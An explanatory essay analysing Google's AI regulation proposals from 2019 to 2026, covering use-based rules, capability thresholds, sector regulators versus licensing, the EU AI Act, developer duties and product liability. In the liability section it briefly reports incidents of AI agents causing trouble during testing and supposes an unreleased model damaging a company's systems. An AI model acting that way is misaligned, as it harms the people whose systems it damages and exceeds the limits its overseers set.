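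These rules belong to the second of the Policy Agenda's three pillars, responsibility. The first, opportunity, covers research funding, training, and data and copyright laws favourable to AI. It includes a safe harbour from competition law for companies collaborating on AI safety research, which might otherwise look like collusion. Under the third, security, Google asked for trade controls on specific dangerous uses of AI software and on organisations whose support for AI research could threaten global security. It also wanted governments and companies to share information about security weaknesses. Walker suggested that leading AI companies could form a Global Forum on AI, modelled on the technology industry's forum against terrorism.

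In a single line under security, Google made an exception to its principle of regulating uses. It asked governments to consider thresholds of size or capability above which AI systems "may present novel risks that require additional oversight". Such a threshold applies to the model itself, even if customers use it only for harmless tasks. There is good reason for this exception, because waiting to see what each customer does with a model may be too late if it could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack.

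In 2023 Google only asked governments to consider the idea. In June 2026 it proposed a regulatory body that could at first cover models trained with 10^26 or more calculations and later switch to a test of capability. For everyday AI, Google still wanted rules to address "outputs, not inputs".

### What the Opportunity Agenda adds

Most of *The AI Opportunity Agenda* is about what governments should do to get more AI built and used. Walker explained the emphasis on use by arguing that, in technology competitions, those who deploy an invention best often beat those who invent it first.

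Google proposed a Global Resource for AI Research, through which governments would give academics, start-ups and smaller companies access to computing power, data and software. It wanted the resource to reach developing countries too. It cited as a model an institute in Sofia, Bulgaria, that it had helped launch by investing in cloud infrastructure. Shared computing would help because few universities can afford to train large models.

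On copyright, Google wanted exceptions that let developers train AI on publicly available data. It called a supportive copyright framework "one strong predictor" of whether a country will lead in AI, but offered no evidence. Its tone had changed since May, when the Policy Agenda paired fair use with "choice and control" for publishers and creators over the reproduction of their works. In November Google asked governments to make sure that policymaking fully represented users, scientists, innovators and "the creators using these tools", which leaves out creators who don't use the tools but whose work developers train on.

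Google also asked for trade agreements that protect the movement of data across borders, and worried that governments were backing away from such commitments. It argued that data from more places would make AI systems less biased and more useful around the world. It proposed easier immigration for AI experts and a global "AI corps" to provide practical training. It also called for help for people whose jobs AI affects, especially lower-wage workers and rural or underserved communities, and admitted that earlier programmes for displaced workers had been insufficient.

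Google also asked governments to look for public services that AI could improve, and to adopt "cloud-first" standards, which favour renting computing over the internet. It repeated this request in its *US AI Opportunity Agenda*, a two-page version for the United States. Cloud services can be cheaper and safer than an agency's own ageing servers, but Google sells them, so this is one of the requests from which it stood to gain most directly. However, it also asked for transparent procurement rules that encourage fair competition.

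Google's most important new proposal for regulation was that regulators should ask what rules would "facilitate the adoption of AI", as well as how to deal with risk proportionately. Common technical standards, for example, can do both, because they let a small firm show that it complies without hiring a lawyer to interpret the law. Google also argued that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so protective rules can increase adoption.

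This argument works less well for the tool that screens job applicants, because the employer decides whether to adopt it and the applicants' distrust may cost the vendor nothing. A rule that entitled applicants to know why the software had rejected them could protect them but reduce sales, and Google didn't explain whether protection or sales should take priority.

The Opportunity Agenda also qualifies the sectoral approach. Google warned against "siloed" regulation and against leaving a critical element of AI policy to one agency that might ignore other interests. It wanted governments to coordinate their agencies and consider having a central group of experts advise them. This resembles the "hub-and-spoke" model in Google's June 2023 advice to the US Commerce Department, which Search Engine Journal summarised.

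### How Google's position changed

Google became more willing to accept mandatory duties, at least until November 2023. In the 2020 framework paper, it suggested pilot programmes, guidance and "behavioral nudges", but named no specific duty for companies. In the Recommendations, it called a documented risk assessment before any launch a reasonable expectation and supported some compulsory disclosure. The Policy Agenda lists legal requirements for high-risk systems. The Opportunity Agenda adds no such duties, although Google still wanted regulators to make clear which uses they disallow.

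Google's position on explainability changed much less. The Recommendations state that there is generally "little need for regulatory encouragement" of explainable AI, because customers avoid systems they don't understand. Google also warned that a duty to explain every outcome in detail would limit developers to very simple techniques, and pointed out that human decision-makers often can't or won't give their real reasons. The last point is fair when applied to recruiters. But the market argument assumes that the person who wants the explanation is the customer. An employer may prefer software whose decisions can't be explained, since an explanation could give a rejected applicant grounds to sue.

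In 2023, Google still didn't endorse a duty to explain individual decisions. The Policy Agenda treats interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, as a research topic, and its disclosure rules cover the system as a whole. An applicant might learn that the screening tool has trouble with career breaks, but not whether that was why it rejected her.

The largest change concerned who is responsible. Under the brickmaker argument, the deployer alone was responsible for disclosure and documentation. In the Policy Agenda, documentation has to include advice for "independent deployers". A deployer would have little reason to write advice to itself, so at least part of the duty must fall on the developer. Google also asked governments to clarify the potential liability of everyone from researchers to end users when someone misuses AI. By November it wanted regulators to determine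 whether developers, deployers or users were "most likely to have control over harm prevention and mitigation", and to hold those parties accountable.

That is a better principle than the brickmaker's, and it gives different answers for different faults. The vendor is best placed to fix screening software that marks down applicants with foreign degrees because of how the vendor trained it, while the retailer is best placed to fix a cut-off it has set so high that only people with an unbroken work history get through. Google never announced that it had dropped the older view. Under the newer one, regulators have to find out who controls what, and they can hardly do that unless the vendor is required to tell them how the software works.

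## Objections to Google's approach and the evidence on them

### Are company restraint and existing law enough?

The trade press read the 2019 paper as a request for light regulation. MeriTalk's *Google calls for flexible government regulations on AI* reported that Google wanted governments to avoid excessive rules, and Biometric Update described the approach to legislation as limited. The German Marshall Fund disputed Google's claim that companies' own rules and existing law were largely working, citing two cases in which they weren't.

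American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict which offenders would commit more crimes. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants, but many courts kept using it. Researchers found that several widely used face recognition systems were far less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM corrected their systems quickly, while Amazon blamed user error.

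COMPAS is a contested example, because researchers disagree about what a fair score would be. It is still awkward for Google, because the program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The Fund argued that if the law can't control a simple program, it is hard to see how it would control a complex one. In both cases journalists or academics found the fault, and a law against discrimination does little until somebody discovers the bias.

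Google had a partial reply. It never claimed that existing law covered everything, and by the time of the Recommendations it was calling self-regulation vital but "not enough". The Fund also agreed that AI doesn't need its own field of regulation, and wanted existing enforcement bodies to have more technical staff, better tools for testing AI and enough legal power to compel responsible behaviour.

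Google's own conduct is useful evidence on whether companies restrain themselves. In March 2019 it announced an external council to advise on hard cases such as facial recognition. Its internal reviewers had already completed more than 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019), but nobody outside the company took part. Davies (2019), in *Google weighs in with its own AI ethics ideas*, called the council "just another form of lobbying" and expected most members to be friendly to Google.

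Google's council of outside advisers had eight members and was to meet four times that year, according to Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company*. Google employees and academics petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it could give any advice. This shows that the company could remove its outside advisers as easily as it had appointed them, but not whether it would have followed their advice.

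Google's revision of its AI Principles is stronger evidence. In February 2025 the company dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights in the new principles.

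Google's 2018 pledge on military work lasted less than seven years, and Google needed no outside approval to remove it. A company can have good reasons to change its mind about such work, but this supports Google's 2019 statement that companies alone should not set the limits on the most contentious uses of AI.

Nobody has counted how often existing law works. Two cases chosen by a critic can't establish a rate, and neither can Google's unsupported statement that things had mostly gone well. Researchers could settle the question by taking a large sample of faults in AI systems and recording who found each one, how long the company took to fix it and whether the people harmed got a remedy.

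### Does the advice serve Google's business?

Much of what Google recommended would save it money, since deployers would carry the duties, courts would limit liability and copyright law would let it train on public data. Google also had many chances to make its case. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reported that 86% of the AI meetings held by high-level European Commission officials that year were with industry, and that Pichai met three commissioners in a single day. These figures measure access rather than influence, and the final AI Act includes duties that Google had argued against.

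People with no stake in Google's profits have reached some of the same conclusions. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of AI companies, wanted AI systems to be certified before release. But she thought the process should depend on what the system is for, and that existing agencies should keep their jurisdiction, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar*. Google's financial interest is a good reason to check its factual claims, such as those about liability and innovation, but it doesn't make the case for sector regulators wrong.

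### Who should enforce the rules?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements", as Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023) records. He wanted a new agency to issue the licences. The Commerce Department was then collecting views on how to hold AI companies accountable, and it received more than 1,400 comments by its June deadline. In its comment, Google rejected a "Department of AI" and proposed that a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, should advise the sector regulators.

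The EU was meanwhile negotiating the AI Act, so governments had three models to choose from.

| | EU AI Act | OpenAI, May 2023 | Google, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers duties | The use, with separate rules for general-purpose models | The model's capability | The use, as each sector's rules define it |
| Who enforces | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | A new licensing agency | Existing sector regulators, with advice from NIST |
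| Main power before release | Required assessments for high-risk uses | Refusal of a licence | Whatever each regulator already has |

The obvious objection to Google's model is that NIST can't enforce anything. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out that Congress would have to give it that power. Google could answer that NIST would only advise and that the medical or banking regulator would handle enforcement. That answer is fair for hospitals and banks, whose regulators can already punish companies.

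Google's reliance on existing regulators also works poorly where they lack the legal power to act. After reading the comments it received, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk AI. It noted that some may lack the legal authority to do so, according to Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*. Google's model would therefore need new legislation in some sectors, even though its main attraction was that the necessary agencies already existed.

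Licensing has its own problems. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, complained in *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* that regulators were treating new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". Other sceptics told the Washington Examiner that licences could protect established companies and hold back open-source developers. These are good arguments against licensing every AI product, but OpenAI's founders were mainly worried about systems above a certain capability level. Walker told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, so Google's position was closer to OpenAI's than it appeared from the headlines. Congress has not created such an agency.

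Google also overstated the contrast between having one AI law and having many regulators. The EU AI Act is a single law, but it leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities, including the financial supervisors that already oversee banks. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

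The Act classifies the recruitment tool as high-risk, so the vendor has to manage its risks, document it and design it for human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

After that date, hiring software could provide a reasonable test. Many of the same products are sold in both Europe and the United States, and American regulators rely mostly on general discrimination law. If European authorities find faults that American regulators miss, the extra paperwork will have had some benefit. If both find the same faults, or neither finds any, Google's case for relying on existing agencies will look much stronger.

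### Should developers carry duties?

Google compared the supplier of an AI component to a brickmaker who can't foresee every building their bricks will go into, and made a similar argument in Brussels. It welcomed the Commission's risk-based proposal in 2021 but wanted the law to distinguish the providers of general-purpose AI from the businesses that deploy it, the New Statesman reported. In a document sent to commissioners' offices in the summer of 2022, Google argued that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", and warned that classing them as high-risk could harm consumers and hamper innovation in Europe.

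Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained the document through a freedom of information request. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) accused large technology companies of trying to evade responsibility by passing compliance to "downstream deployers". The group is hardly neutral, but Google's own words support part of this charge, that it wanted the duties to fall on deployers.

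More than 50 institutions and experts signed an open letter in April 2023 against exempting general-purpose AI. One signatory, Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker, argued that an exemption would let the companies that make the most important choices about how models work escape scrutiny (Perrigo, 2023, *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*). Only the developer knows how it trained the model and can retrain it, so the vendor of a recruitment tool may be able to detect a bias that comes from the underlying model but may be unable to remove it.

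Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that even the creators of these models don't know everything the models can do. This slightly supports Google's position, because a developer can't warn customers about an ability it hasn't discovered. But it is also a reason to require developers to look for such abilities, since each customer sees only a small part of what the model does.

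The final Act took a middle course. It doesn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but developers have to document their models, tell the companies that build on them about capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that turns such a model into a recruitment tool takes on the high-risk duties itself, and the model's developer doesn't have to inspect the tool.

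The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

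A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Google signed it in 2025, though Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The code requires companies to assign four responsibilities, so the compliance work does not fall on deployers alone. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

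Google's position had changed considerably by June 2026. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It would write and enforce binding rules for frontier model developers, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. It could offer market salaries, which would help it hire people who understand the technology.

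Each developer would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, security measures and plans for incidents. Independent auditors would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would attest that it had before releasing a materially new model. Auditors would test the models themselves only after the organisation had adopted technical standards. Google's provisional threshold of 10^26 training calculations is ten times the EU's figure. Google admitted that any such threshold would include some harmless models and exclude some dangerous ones.

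For everyday AI, Google wanted governments to rely on existing law, with some additions. It supported federal rules requiring watermarks or similar markers in AI-generated media, and rules to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependency in children.

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, criticised this division in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. Google had reserved its new institution for dramatic dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Gondwe argued that many everyday harms build up through repeated small decisions, so no single act breaks the law and no single company is clearly responsible. If an employer used AI to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, each decision might be lawful, but together they could leave workers with much less power to object.

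Gondwe also doubted that the new body would be independent, since the companies would fund it, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. Google wanted the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", and he feared that a company's release schedule could become part of the national interest. Google hoped that other countries would accept the body's approvals. This would save money for countries with few AI experts, but they would have little say in which risks the American body checked.

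Gondwe did not reject the plan, but he asked for a public-interest majority on the board, legally required funding with an independent administrator, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies. The public summaries matter most in the early years. Google wanted audit reports to stay confidential, and it wanted companies to be able to respond and plan corrections before auditors finalised the reports, so outsiders could hardly tell a strict regulator from a lenient one.

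Google defended the model by citing existing industry-funded regulators. The one that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission is a reasonable precedent. Google also cited the American Medical Association, which is not a reasonable precedent because it is a membership body, and state boards license doctors.

Incident reports could show how strong developers' duties should be. If investigators usually trace harm to the model, as with a bias that appears in every product built on it, developers need strong duties. Google's older view is more convincing if the harm usually comes from customers' settings or misuse. Investigators need the developer's records to tell which caused the harm, and companies that build on a model rarely have access to them.

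### Should liability be stricter?

Google asked governments in 2019 to leave general liability law alone until research showed that it was failing. In response, the German Marshall Fund pointed to the history of personal computers, in which early software licences limited the seller's liability. It blamed those limits for "radical underinvestment in security". This account is plausible, but the Fund also wrote that companies such as Microsoft improved their security after serious flaws came to light. Reputation and customer pressure may therefore have led to some of the improvements that liability would have brought about.

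In its 2021 comments to the Commission, Google argued that officials should first see which problems remained once the AI Act was in place. This advice was sensible at the time but has aged badly, because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and people harmed before December 2027 can't benefit from them.

The EU went ahead with strict liability for software, including AI, by treating it as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive. According to Reed Smith, a missing security update can count as a defect, and companies can't use a contract to escape liability. Where technical complexity makes proof too difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Google had accepted in 2021 that courts might need to shift the burden of proof if it would otherwise be an unreasonable obstacle.

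The Directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by 9 December (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Many were slow to do so, and only about a third had published draft bills by June (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a country passes its law, victims there generally can't rely on the Directive against a company.

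The new rules cover less than their critics feared. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the seller of an AI agent is liable for harm to people even when the seller is not at fault, but is not liable for money the agent loses. A patient could have a claim if the hospital's software missed their tumour. But an applicant wrongly rejected by the recruitment tool could not use the Directive to recover lost wages, and would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

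The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

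The argument returned in October 2026, when members of the European Parliament split over whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member who favoured the rules said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects the renewed debate to recent incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during testing. The Product Liability Directive helps little in such cases, because it covers only products already on the market or in use and compensates only individuals. If an unreleased model damaged a company's systems, the company would need another basis for its claim.

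### Which of Google's predictions can now be tested?

Google predicted in 2019 that strict liability would discourage innovation and competition. In 2021 it warned that strict liability for any bug could "effectively forestall the deployment of virtually all software in Europe". The Directive can be used to test the 2019 prediction, but it isn't a fair test of the more extreme 2021 warning because it doesn't make companies liable for every bug. Researchers could check whether companies withdraw products from Europe, delay them or pay much more for insurance, and whether small firms suffer most. They would have to separate these effects from those of the AI Act, which won't be easy.

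Early signs don't suggest a collapse. Companies have known the Directive's text since 2024 and have kept releasing software. Januschewsky, who runs a small Austrian business, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build their own software, yet he planned to begin testing his first app with outside users in mid-December. One person's plans are weak evidence, but Google's prediction was about firms like his.

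The Directive also imposes joint liability, so its effects can be used to test Google's claim that this makes small suppliers careless. A manufacturer that has paid a victim can normally recover money from the supplier at fault, but the Directive allows it to waive this right by agreement with a small software supplier. If Google was right, suppliers with such agreements should produce dangerous defects more often than similar suppliers without them. The difference may disappear, however, if manufacturers respond by inspecting those suppliers more closely.

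Google's warning about "defective information" will probably remain untested, because the Directive doesn't treat information as a product. Google's broadest prediction, that existing governance would be enough in the vast majority of cases, is also hard to test because Google never said what would count as a case or as enough.
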